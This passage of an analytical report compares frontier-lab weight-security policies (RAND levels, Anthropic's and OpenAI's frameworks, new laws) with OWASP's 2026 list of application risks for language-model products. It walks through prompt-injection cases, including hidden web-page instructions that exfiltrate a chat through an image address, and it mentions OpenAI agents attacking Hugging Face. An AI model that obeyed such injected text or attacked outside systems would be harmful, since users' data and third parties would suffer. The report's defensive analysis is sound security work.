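The recommendation of SL4 for automated research may be too weak for its purpose. Anthropic wants developers to argue convincingly that stealing the weights wouldn't make even groups backed by top-tier states much more able to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious top priority. Anthropic says the requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers, which leaves room for a higher level. However, Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, claims standards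 like SL5 aren't currently possible.

Anthropic has also changed when the SL4 recommendation applies. One trigger used to be a model that could "significantly help" threat actors make novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the trigger is now a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The outlet says Anthropic concedes in its risk report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. That uplift might have met the old one. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it has in mind.

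The new policy can still force a delay in certain situations. If Anthropic is about to have a model that automates AI research and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor finds a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. Each commitment depends on strong evidence about what competitors are doing, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

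Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They think it's better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it wouldn't follow in practice. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency measures. On weight security alone, Anthropic clearly promises less for future models under the new policy, but the change doesn't reduce the protection it already had.

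### Goals in place of requirements

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap instead of fixed requirements for future models. The roadmap lists goals that aren't hard commitments, and Anthropic grades itself on them. One goal is particularly relevant to SL5 because it tests whether a working AI company could operate on isolated networks at all.

According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company planned in February to start ambitious security projects by 1 April. One idea was a small mock research environment with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical security, which would show how much extreme security slowed people down. Anthropic launched the project on time and set a deadline of 15 May for a parts inventory and a first cost estimate. In May it moved the deadline to 30 September to free resources for general hardening. It also said that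 early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

By October 2026 Anthropic was more positive, saying in the roadmap that it had broadly achieved the goal (Anthropic, 2026). It built prototype environments, ran workloads in them to see how they affected productivity, and began putting some of the controls into production. It plans to run models for users in isolated environments soon. But it didn't focus on the physical security that was supposed to accompany the isolated networks, and it doesn't give the productivity figures, which outsiders would most like to know.

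In a second project, Anthropic built a prototype to detect tampering. It checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, so that an attacker couldn't secretly swap in a modified model. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one harmless glitch.

Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. By July 2027, it aims to have made a strong majority, but not all, of the improvements on its list for hardening its systems generally, including against attempts to compromise the weights. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. If all of these dates are right, the model most tempting to steal will exist for some time before the defences designed for it are ready.

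### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a Critical capability, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. This matters for theft because unreleased models can be stolen too.

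According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, security controls apply once a model reaches High in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement. The commentary adds that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

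In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It also cited the July incident in which its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by tightening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

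For Astra, OpenAI required monitoring of every application in which the model acts as an agent, including during training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and trigger a security response that can interrupt risky actions. OpenAI also said it would recommend security controls to outside organisations that ran higher-risk tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes further measures, including classifiers that track the model's internal activity. It also reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model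 two days later.

These measures mostly address what the model itself might do, whereas RAND's levels address theft. But the measures show that a developer will accept an expensive delay for security when it thinks the danger is immediate. Anthropic reasonably fears that a company would be badly hurt if it slowed down alone, but a pause of a few weeks evidently didn't ruin OpenAI.

### From policy to law

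How much of this has become law matters because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever its board agrees, but it can't rewrite a statute. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spells out the AI Act's relevant provisions in detail.

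All of these texts are final, but the RAISE Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's new risk reports closely match existing regulatory expectations. SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European Code has its own Safety and Security Reports.

Developers have written a second set of documents to address their legal duties. Anthropic covers its duties in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public governance document focused on specific regulatory obligations. It has sections on security risk management, cyber offence, loss of control and incident reporting. Anyone who wants to know how well a company has promised to guard its weights now has to read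 both sets.

Anthropic has also proposed a law. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) would count any "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights" as a critical safety incident, along with malicious changes to the weights. The definition lists these separately from harm, so a theft would count even before anyone misused the model. The proposal takes its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53. Its definition of an incident doesn't specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop.

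### What level has anyone reached?

Thiergart gave the best-known public estimate of frontier developers' levels in a May 2025 talk. She guessed that most were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She pointed out that no company states its level publicly. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which had around 40 members at the time, so her guess is better informed than most. But she gave no evidence for it and didn't name any company's level, and the guess is now more than a year old.

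In the same month, Anthropic declared in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had implemented the ASL-3 standards as it released Claude Opus 4. Under its policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard. Given the exclusion of insiders with access, the declaration can't simply be read as a claim to SL3.

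Anthropic has published more since then, though not much of it concerns weights. Its first risk report, from February 2026, devotes about two of its more than one hundred pages to the security overview and notable controls, according to the contents page. The August report has an appendix on weight security, according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post also notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, but the lapse is also a good reason not to treat a company's sincere belief in its safeguards as proof that they work.

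METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to non-public material when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which did not concern theft of the weights. In its original review, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low.

### Secrecy and checking

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what a good argument is. Williams and Freund make a milder version of the same criticism, that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

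Developers reply that publishing the details would help thieves. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections, and it described its planned ASL-3 controls only in outline for the same reason. This reasoning is clearly right for some controls, such as fake weights, which are useless as a trap if the thief knows which weights are fake.

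The reply is a reason not to publish, but an auditor could still inspect the traps and tell the public only whether the company passed. Even announcing a level gives something away, since a state that learns a developer is at SL2 knows that an ordinary operation will probably succeed. A developer at SL4 has less to lose from announcing its level and might deter some attackers by doing so. The companies with the weakest security therefore have the best excuse for silence, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what a company's silence means.

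Anthropic has taken some steps towards inspection. It must disclose that each redaction exists, share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and bring in an outside reviewer when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can also demand an outside review, but The Next Web reported that the Trust hadn't done so.

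None of this tests whether someone could steal the weights. Anthropic chooses its reviewers for their expertise in evaluating dangerous capabilities, which is a different skill from breaking into a network. It also commissions a third-party review roughly every year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures and explicitly excludes outcomes. The old ASL-3 standard called for independent attack teams and sample audits, with findings reported to management. Such tests may well be continuing and may be excellent, but the public has no way to check.

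### What self-regulation lacks

Other dangerous industries have had this problem for longer. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identified four things that a regime needs:

- **Leadership and institutional capacity:** a body with the authority, money and expertise to run it.
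- **Security requirements:** common expectations for how firms protect their systems, data and buildings.
- **Compliance verification:** audits, reports and other ways of finding out whether firms meet them.
- **Enforcement mechanisms:** penalties, or the loss of some benefit, for firms that don't.

Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and more had security gaps. Anthropic's policy has some version of each: an officer in charge, a set of protections, internal reviews, and a channel for staff to report violations. But the company supplies all four itself, and the main penalty for missing a security goal is embarrassment. The policy's requirements also don't bind anyone else, so they can't solve the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for weakening them.

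Mitch and colleagues compared self-regulation, with some voluntary help from government, against three possible regimes:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
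| Self-regulation with public-private collaboration | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, so they are only a rough guide. The reasoning behind them is more useful. A voluntary regime has to keep its standards low enough to attract companies. Only the legally binding version could set requirements strict enough to stop state attackers, but it would also be the most expensive for developers.

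The regimes with enforcement also offer a way around the secrecy problem. Under government standards, a developer would submit its security plan to a regulator, inspectors would visit, and government hackers would try to break in. Even under the industry-run scheme, an outside auditor would check each company and list those that passed in a public registry. A thief would learn very little from the list, but customers would learn that someone other than the developer had checked its security. Under the industry scheme, however, developers would have helped decide the criteria for passing.

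## The case for starting from the application

A bank that found its supplier in such a registry would still know nothing about the security of its own assistant. People who start from the application think most organisations are in the same position, because they rent a model and can lose only the data they give it and whatever its tools can access.

OWASP (2023) wrote its first list for the developers, data scientists and security experts who build on language models. At the time, businesses were putting models into their products faster than anyone was working out how to secure them. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the leads of the 2026 edition: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." A bank couldn't build such a model, but it controls the software around the model it uses. The leads want that software to keep a fooled model from breaking anything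 important.

### How OWASP makes the list

For the 2023 edition, nearly 500 experts from AI and security companies, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 possible threats. They voted in several rounds until ten remained, and small teams then checked each entry and put it out for public review.

OWASP also ranked the 2025 edition, published in November 2024, by vote. For 2026 it added incident data. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a company that sells security testing for AI agents, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project leads didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement.

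The table shows the result. Its last column follows OWASP's arrangement of the risks in three rings: ways in, amplifiers that carry an attack further, and the resulting harms. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) summarizes this arrangement in French and is the source for the column.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | Closest 2023 entry (rank) | Place in an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
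| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Prompt injection (1) | Way in |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure (6) | Harm |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Excessive agency (8) | Amplifier |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Supply chain vulnerabilities (5) | Way in |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Training data poisoning (3) | Way in |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Model denial of service (4), model theft (10) | Harm |
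| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Overreliance (9) | Harm |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | None | Amplifier |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | None | Amplifier |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Insecure output handling (2) | Amplifier |

Because the entries describe different stages, one attack can involve several of them. The invoice attack on the bank starts with prompt injection and does its damage through excessive agency, and the bank could stop it at either point. An entry's rank therefore doesn't show how much harm a team would avoid by fixing that entry alone.

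### Prompt injection

Older software has a reliable way to stop a computer from mistaking data for commands. For example, a program can send a database a command with a blank in it, and send the customer's name separately to fill it. The database then treats whatever the customer types as a name. Respan reports that, according to OWASP's 2026 entry, language models have no clean equivalent.

The model receives the bank's standing instructions, the customer's question and the text of the uploaded invoice as one stream of tokens. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* contrasts this with an operating system, where hardware enforces a boundary between the system's core and ordinary programs. Nothing enforces such a boundary inside a model's input. A developer can train the model to give the bank's instructions priority, but this only makes it more likely to follow them.

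In a direct injection, the attacker types the malicious text into the chat. In an indirect one, the attacker puts it somewhere the model will read it. OWASP gave an example in 2023 that needs no special tools at all:

1. An attacker hides instructions in a web page.
2. A user asks an assistant to summarise the page.
3. The instructions get the model to add an image to its answer, with a summary of the user's private conversation inside the image's web address.
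4. The user's browser tries to load the image, which sends the summary to the attacker.

The user only asked for a summary. In another of OWASP's examples, a job applicant submits a résumé with hidden text that makes the model recommend the applicant. The text only has to be readable to the model, so a human reader may not be able to see it.

The 2026 edition adds coverage of instructions hidden in images and audio. It also covers injections that get into an assistant's long-term memory or document store, where they can affect every later session that reads them. If the bank's assistant saved the malicious invoice to a shared store, the assistant could later mislead customers who had never dealt with the person who wrote the invoice.

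Filters help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter catches 99 out of 100 attempts, someone who tries 300 different wordings has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. OWASP therefore concentrates on limiting the consequences of a successful attack. In 2023 it advised developers to give the model its own credentials with as little access as possible, label untrusted content as such, and ask the user to approve privileged actions such as sending an email.

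Approval may not protect the customer, because a compromised model can also hide or change information before the user sees it, as OWASP warned. If the fooled assistant writes the payment description, the customer may approve "electricity bill" while the money goes to a thief. The bank's own code should therefore take the payee and amount directly from the payment order and show them to the customer.

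### Sensitive information disclosure

This entry covers confidential data leaked through unapproved channels. It rose from sixth place in 2023 to second in 2025. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, OWASP's Steve Wilson said the entry rose because developers often assumed, despite repeated leaks, that models would protect private data by themselves.

In the obvious case, the assistant tells one customer another customer's balance. Infosecurity Magazine describes a common route in which people accidentally enter personal data or passwords into a model and the system later reveals them to someone else. The 2026 entry also includes channels a developer might not think of as outputs, such as logs, the model's written reasoning, and the information it passes to its tools.

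The speed of a reply can also reveal information. Suppose the bank stores recent answers to avoid running the model again for the same question. A stranger who asks a very specific question and gets an unusually fast answer could infer that somebody else has already asked it.

OWASP wants developers to apply the same rules to all these channels as to the reply. For the bank, the surest protection is to check who is logged in and fetch only that customer's records, since the model can't reveal data it never received. This works less well for an assistant that employees use, because their jobs may require access to thousands of accounts.

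### Excessive agency

OWASP defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. If the assistant misunderstands an honest customer and pays the wrong person, the bank has the same problem as if an attacker had fooled the assistant.

The bank's assistant could have all three causes OWASP identifies. It has excessive functionality if it only needs to read messages but its email tool can also send them. It has excessive permissions if it only needs to look up balances but its database login can also change or delete them. It has excessive autonomy if it can make a large payment without anyone confirming it.

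Writing "never pay more than £500" in the assistant's instructions won't fix this, because an attacker who fools the model may also persuade it to ignore the rule. The 2026 entry puts the fix in ordinary code, which holds the credentials. A policy engine checks every privileged request against fixed rules when the model makes it, and fooling the model doesn't change those rules.

An assistant that can only answer questions is much safer than one that can move money, but it's also less useful. Requiring confirmation for everything has a drawback too, because customers will start to confirm without reading. The bank might let the assistant freeze a card immediately, since staff can easily unfreeze it, but require confirmation for any payment to someone new. OWASP's advice is easiest to follow when the assistant has a narrow job. A general office assistant might need to read anything and write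 to anyone, so few of its permissions could be removed.

### Supply chain

A company that builds on AI depends on other people's models and data as well as their software. It may also use adapters, which are small files that change how a model behaves on a particular task. Developers share adapters freely online, and websites convert models between formats or merge several into one. Respan points out that an attacker could tamper with a model at any of these stages without touching the company's own code.

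The 2026 edition adds the case where a model file is misrepresented. Publishers usually describe a model's origins in a document called a model card, but anyone can write one. OWASP therefore favours digital signatures and hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, which a company can use to confirm that it downloaded exactly what the publisher released.

A matching hash doesn't show that the model was clean when the publisher released it, and the bank can't check the hash anyway because it never receives the file. It has to trust that nobody has altered the weights at the developer, so on this entry the application-side argument depends on lab-level security. The bank can still limit what a tampered model could do, just as it does for a fooled one.

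### The other six entries

Data and model poisoning is hard to catch, because a model that misbehaves only when given a certain phrase will pass normal tests. The 2026 entry also covers attacks that use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behaviour.

Vector and embedding weaknesses affect assistants that look up documents. The software turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An attacker can write a document whose embedding is close to that of a common question, and the assistant will then use it even if it contains no instructions. SC Media warns that if several customers share one store, an attacker may learn about other customers' documents even when everyone has to log in.

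Hidden context exposure used to be called system prompt leakage. It now includes everything the application gives the model but doesn't show the user, such as descriptions of the available tools. An attacker who knows which tools exist can more easily write an injection that misuses them. OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders will discover this material, so it shouldn't contain passwords.

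Improper output handling happens when software acts on a model's output without checking it. In OWASP's 2023 example, an application turns users' requests into database commands, and one user asks it to delete every table. The entry fell from fifth to tenth in OWASP's list although its scope grew. Invicti, which sells application-security tools, wrote in its post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the entry fell because those above it had become more urgent.

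Misinformation can mislead a company's own staff as well as its customers. Invicti describes a hypothetical assistant that invents a critical software flaw and files a ticket about it, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. The damage is greater if another program acts on the false report.

Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth partly because some requests now cost far more than others, especially those that make a model reason at length. Limiting the number of requests isn't enough. If the bank allows 1,000 requests a day at one cent each, an attacker can cost it at most $10 a day, but that rises to $1,000 if the attacker finds requests that cost a dollar. OWASP therefore also recommends a cap on spending.

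### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

If OWASP had ranked the risks by incidents alone, prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten. The project leads attribute this to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach the public databases. They say the incident count therefore understates the danger.

This is plausible but would be hard to disprove, because one could say of any popular entry with few incidents that people must be defending against it well. Comparing companies with strong and weak defences would give better evidence, as would counting attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

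Incidents may also be misclassified or go unreported. Victims usually notice the harm before they learn how the attacker got in, so an incident that began with prompt injection might be recorded as a data leak. A bank may quietly fix a private assistant that was compromised by prompt injection, whereas makers of widely used software often have to announce flaws so that customers can install the update. Either problem would make the count too low, without showing that the defences work.

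Prompt injection's first place also depends on how OWASP combined the two measures. If OWASP had used a weighted average of ranks, prompt injection would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, because it came first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents. Sensitive information disclosure, if it was second on both, would score 2 and take first place. OWASP therefore probably used more detail than ranks, such as the margins between entries, or the project leads adjusted the result.

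Voters, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom, though it ranked near the top in the incident data. This was the widest gap on the list. Invicti thinks many teams still judge the risk by how people used models in the past, when a person read the answer and decided what to do. That may be right, but the public can also easily notice and report wrong answers, so a database of AI harms will contain plenty of them, including many that did little damage.

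The vote and the incidents largely matched on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The new evidence helps most on these entries because security professionals have a commercial interest in some of the answers. Companies that sell AI security products sponsor the OWASP project, and security companies contributed to the original list. The voters may still be right, but this is a good reason to check their opinions against other evidence.

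Incident counts can't show whether application flaws matter more than stolen weights, because they don't measure losses and they leave out the secret attacks by states that RAND's experts described. They can help a bank decide which of two problems with its assistant to address first.

### What happened to Model Theft

The 2023 edition did cover stolen weights. OWASP's *LLM10*, the entry on Model Theft, listed advanced persistent threats among the possible thieves. These are well-organised groups, often working for a state, that break into a network and stay there. The entry described an intruder who reaches the model repository through a badly configured network, a disgruntled employee who leaks the model, and an outsider who copies it by asking it many questions. It also mentioned physical theft.

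The advice in OWASP's entry didn't match the thieves it named. The entry recommended strong access controls, a central register of models, audits of the access logs, limits on API calls, watermarks and tighter physical security. Much of this resembles SL1 or SL2 on RAND's scale, and neither level is meant to stop a state. The entry didn't separate defences against an unhappy employee from defences against an intelligence service, so a company could follow all of it without knowing which attackers it had protected itself against.

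In the 2025 edition, OWASP merged the Model Theft entry into Unbounded Consumption. In Respan's reading, the merged entry treats copying as a consequence of unlimited queries. SC Media's summary of the entry includes copying a model through its API, training a competitor on its answers, and side-channel attacks that harvest weights by exploiting input filters. Repository intruders and disgruntled employees no longer appear among the attacks it describes.

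One trace of the older concern remains in the references. *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, a Japanese translation of the entry, lists an article on how Meta's LLaMA model leaked, although that leak did not involve excessive queries.

The merger makes sense for the list's main readers. A bank that rents a model has no model repository to protect from spies, but anyone who runs an application can limit how many questions each user asks. OWASP also seems to prefer broad entries. Respan reports that in 2026 OWASP added several new risks to existing entries because thin new categories would have fragmented the list without improving it. The same preference may help explain why OWASP dropped the separate Model Theft entry, although that entry was already established.

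The 2026 edition still lists copying a model by querying it under Unbounded Consumption, but theft of the weights file itself has no obvious place in Respan's account of the ten entries. The sensitive information disclosure entry describes leaks from a running application, such as through logs and tool calls, though one couldstretch it to cover weights because they are proprietary data. The supply chain entry covers integrity failures, in which someone has replaced or altered a model file. A company that hosts its own model could therefore follow the whole guide without checking who can copy the weights.

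### The documents around the list

OWASP expects people to use the list alongside other frameworks. An appendix to the 2026 edition maps the ten risks to nine of them. These include the first three below but not the last two, which come from NIST.

- **The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications** takes over when the model stops being a component and becomes an actor, with tools, memory and consequences of its own. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first edition to 9 December 2025 and gives its risks as including goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. None of these is theft of the weights. The bank's assistant can freeze cards and set up payments, so the bank needs both lists.
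- **MITRE ATLAS** is a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, arranged by what the attacker wants to achieve at each stage. A security team can use it to work out how an attack might develop. It includes copying a model through the interface that answers queries.
- **NIST's AI Risk Management Framework** is voluntary and covers many harms besides security failures, such as unfair decisions. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It mentions the theft of models through a system's endpoints as a common security concern, but doesn't grade defences by attacker as RAND does.
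- **NIST's AI 100-2** supplies a shared vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It sorts them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life. It classes model extraction as an attack on privacy.
- **NIST's Cyber AI Profile** applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI themselves. Weights come under the same broad goals as an organisation's other assets, such as knowing what it has and controlling who can reach it.

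OWASP has also begun to cover enforcement. In September 2026 it announced that it had been given the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help organisations enforce limits on agents while they run. For the bank, this could be more useful than another description of risks.

### Rare disasters on a list of common risks

The history of Model Theft supports the general objection that ranked lists draw attention to common problems and away from rare, severe ones. If a state stole a frontier model, a simple count would include the theft as one incident among thousands, equal to a chatbot's wrong answer. OWASP made its ranking somewhat more sensitive to frequency in 2026 by giving incidents a quarter of the weight.

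A defender of the list can point to its purpose. OWASP set out in 2023 to give people who build applications practical guidance on the most critical weaknesses, not to rank every danger from AI. An entry on spies at the supplier would replace one that the bank could act on. If the list were ordered by frequency, prompt injection wouldn't be first. Some entries also cover differences in severity. Hidden context exposure, for example, ranges from informational to critical.

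This is a good answer about stolen frontier weights, at least for companies that don't hold any, but it's less convincing about rare disasters in the bank's own systems. A leak of one balance and a leak of every account record both count as sensitive information disclosure, but only the second could ruin the bank. The bank has to make that distinction itself by working out the most that each tool and database login could expose.

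The way people use the list also weakens the defence. OWASP has no legal authority and describes its documents as guidance, but Respan says auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. A questionnaire based on the ten entries may be adequate for a bank that rents its model. If the bank later runs the developer's model on its own premises, it will have a weights file to guard, which the same questionnaire may not cover.

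## Whether the two sides cite each other, and why so little

A bank with both a chat assistant and a weights file to protect needs advice from both sides, but each side's documents rarely tell readers when to consult the other's. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) has 30 references, and none is to OWASP, the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or AI 100-2. The body of the standard doesn't mention them either.

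Instead, 19 of the 30 references are US government documents on topics such as secure rooms, radio emissions and encryption devices. One is SP 800-53, but counting it as a citation of the other side would be misleading, because both sides use that catalogue.

### What six documents cite

Some authors do cite across the divide, and the earliest example is one of the best. In October 2023, before RAND published its levels, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, asked what developers of the most capable models could learn from ordinary cybersecurity. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, and described three ways to check that a developer's defences have no holes:

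- **By function:** list the jobs that an organisation must do, such as governance and insider security, and check that somebody does each one. Ee and colleagues based this on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.
- **By lifecycle:** list what a developer should do at each stage, from design to monitoring after release.
- **By threat:** list the techniques that attackers use, starting from ATLAS.

They thought each approach would miss something. A list of functions makes it hard to see which threats are covered, a list of lifecycle stages can leave out work that spans all of them, and a list of attacks covers only deliberate harm. They also wanted MITRE or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to add attacks on frontier AI to ATLAS, such as compromising a training pipeline. When they applied the function and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading developers made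 in July 2023, they found significant gaps, including in incident response.

On the application side, the mapping appendix to OWASP's 2026 list is an obvious place to look for a lab-level framework. Cyber Security News names eight of the frameworks it covers:

- two more OWASP lists, on agents and on data security
- three MITRE catalogues, covering attacks on AI, attacks on ordinary systems, and software weaknesses
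- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its profile for generative AI
- a matrix of AI controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body

None of the eight comes from the lab side.

*Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reviews frameworks from NIST, MITRE, OWASP and Amazon, and an MIT repository of more than 1,000 AI risks. It does not mention RAND. Weight theft would fit CoSAI's stated scope, which includes building AI systems securely as well as using them. CoSAI lists proprietary algorithms and training data among the assets to protect, but not model weights.

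In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the whole subject in one scheme, which sorts attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. One objective is model theft, with subtechniques that include stealing a model through API queries and reconstructing its weights. No subtechnique specifically covers an employee copying the file, though insufficient access controls appear under another objective. Chang and colleagues cite OWASP, ATLAS and AI 100-2 and compare them in detail. From the lab side, they give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy one sentence, about preventing misuse, and don't mention RAND.

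The last example is RAND's own *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which matches safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life and uses OWASP's lists to identify the threats each safeguard addresses.

In the table, "in passing" means that a paper mentions something from the other side but makes little use of it, and "in substance" means that its own advice draws on that material.

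| Document | Side | What it cites from the other side | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ee and colleagues, October 2023 | Lab | AI Risk Management Framework, ATLAS | In substance |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Lab | Nothing | Not at all |
| Hodgson and colleagues, 2026 | Both | OWASP's lists, applied to model weights | In substance |
| CoSAI, July 2025 | Application | Nothing | Not at all |
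| Chang and colleagues, December 2025 | Application | Anthropic's policy | In passing |
| OWASP's mapping appendix, August 2026 | Application | Nothing among the eight frameworks named above | Apparently not at all |

Six documents are too few to show how common cross-citation is, and they leave out several important ones, including RAND's 2024 report, the developers' own policies and NIST's AI 100-2. The rating for OWASP covers only the appendix, so it would miss any lab-level report listed in an individual entry's reading list.

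A count of names also misses borrowed ideas. For example, Hodgson and colleagues' tool calls for storing weights on secure servers and not on local devices. RAND asks for much the same at SL2, but the tool's table of weight controls doesn't mention RAND's security levels. The count does suggest that authors on each side can write at length about AI security without mentioning the other side's main documents, though nothing prevents them from citing those documents.

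### A mapping to an entry that no longer exists

RAND's tool also shows how quickly a cross-reference can go out of date. Its *Deploy* page lists 19 controls for model weights and the threats each one mitigates. The threats come from OWASP and from BIML, a research institute that studies machine learning security. Sixteen of the controls map to "LLM10: Model Theft". They include encrypting the weights, isolating the systems that store them, and protecting the building with badges, guards and surveillance. The other three are for detecting altered weights and patching software.

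Only OWASP's 2023 list used that label for Model Theft. The tenth entry in the current edition is Improper Output Handling, so a reader who looked up the label there would conclude that security guards stop software from acting on a model's unchecked output.

Model Theft was the only relevant entry in the LLM Top 10 for 15 of the 16 controls, so without it those 15 map to nothing on that list. Mapping them to Unbounded Consumption, which absorbed Model Theft, wouldn't work, because a guard at the door doesn't affect how many questions a customer asks. All 16 controls also map to "ML05: Model Stealing Attack", from a separate OWASP list about machine learning in general.

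RAND's *Operate* also uses the old label, mapping at least seven controls for models in use to Model Theft. One of these controls is to replace a deployed model with another "below the capability threshold". Developers' safety policies use this language, so RAND was connecting an idea from the lab side to an entry on an application-side list, which was reasonable while the entry existed.

Dropping the Model Theft entry could also change which controls look most valuable. According to RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, the tool adds up the weighted threats that each control addresses to identify which controls might reduce risk the most. If every threat counted equally, badges and guards would score 3, for Model Theft, ML05 and a supply chain attack, and a limit on the number of requests would also score 3. Without Model Theft, badges and guards would fall to 2 and rank below the request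 limit, even though a break-in would be no less likely. The request limit would stay at 3 because OWASP kept the threats it addresses.

RAND's actual weights may reduce this effect, but adding up threats generally favours controls that address many listed threats over those that address one very serious threat. If each threat again counts equally, auditing how people use a model's interface scores 19, more than six times the score for guards. That ranking may suit a bank that rents its model, but it would be a poor guide for a developer worried about spies. The tables of controls also don't show which attackers each control would stop, so readers would need RAND's levels as well to find out.

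### The case for a division of labour

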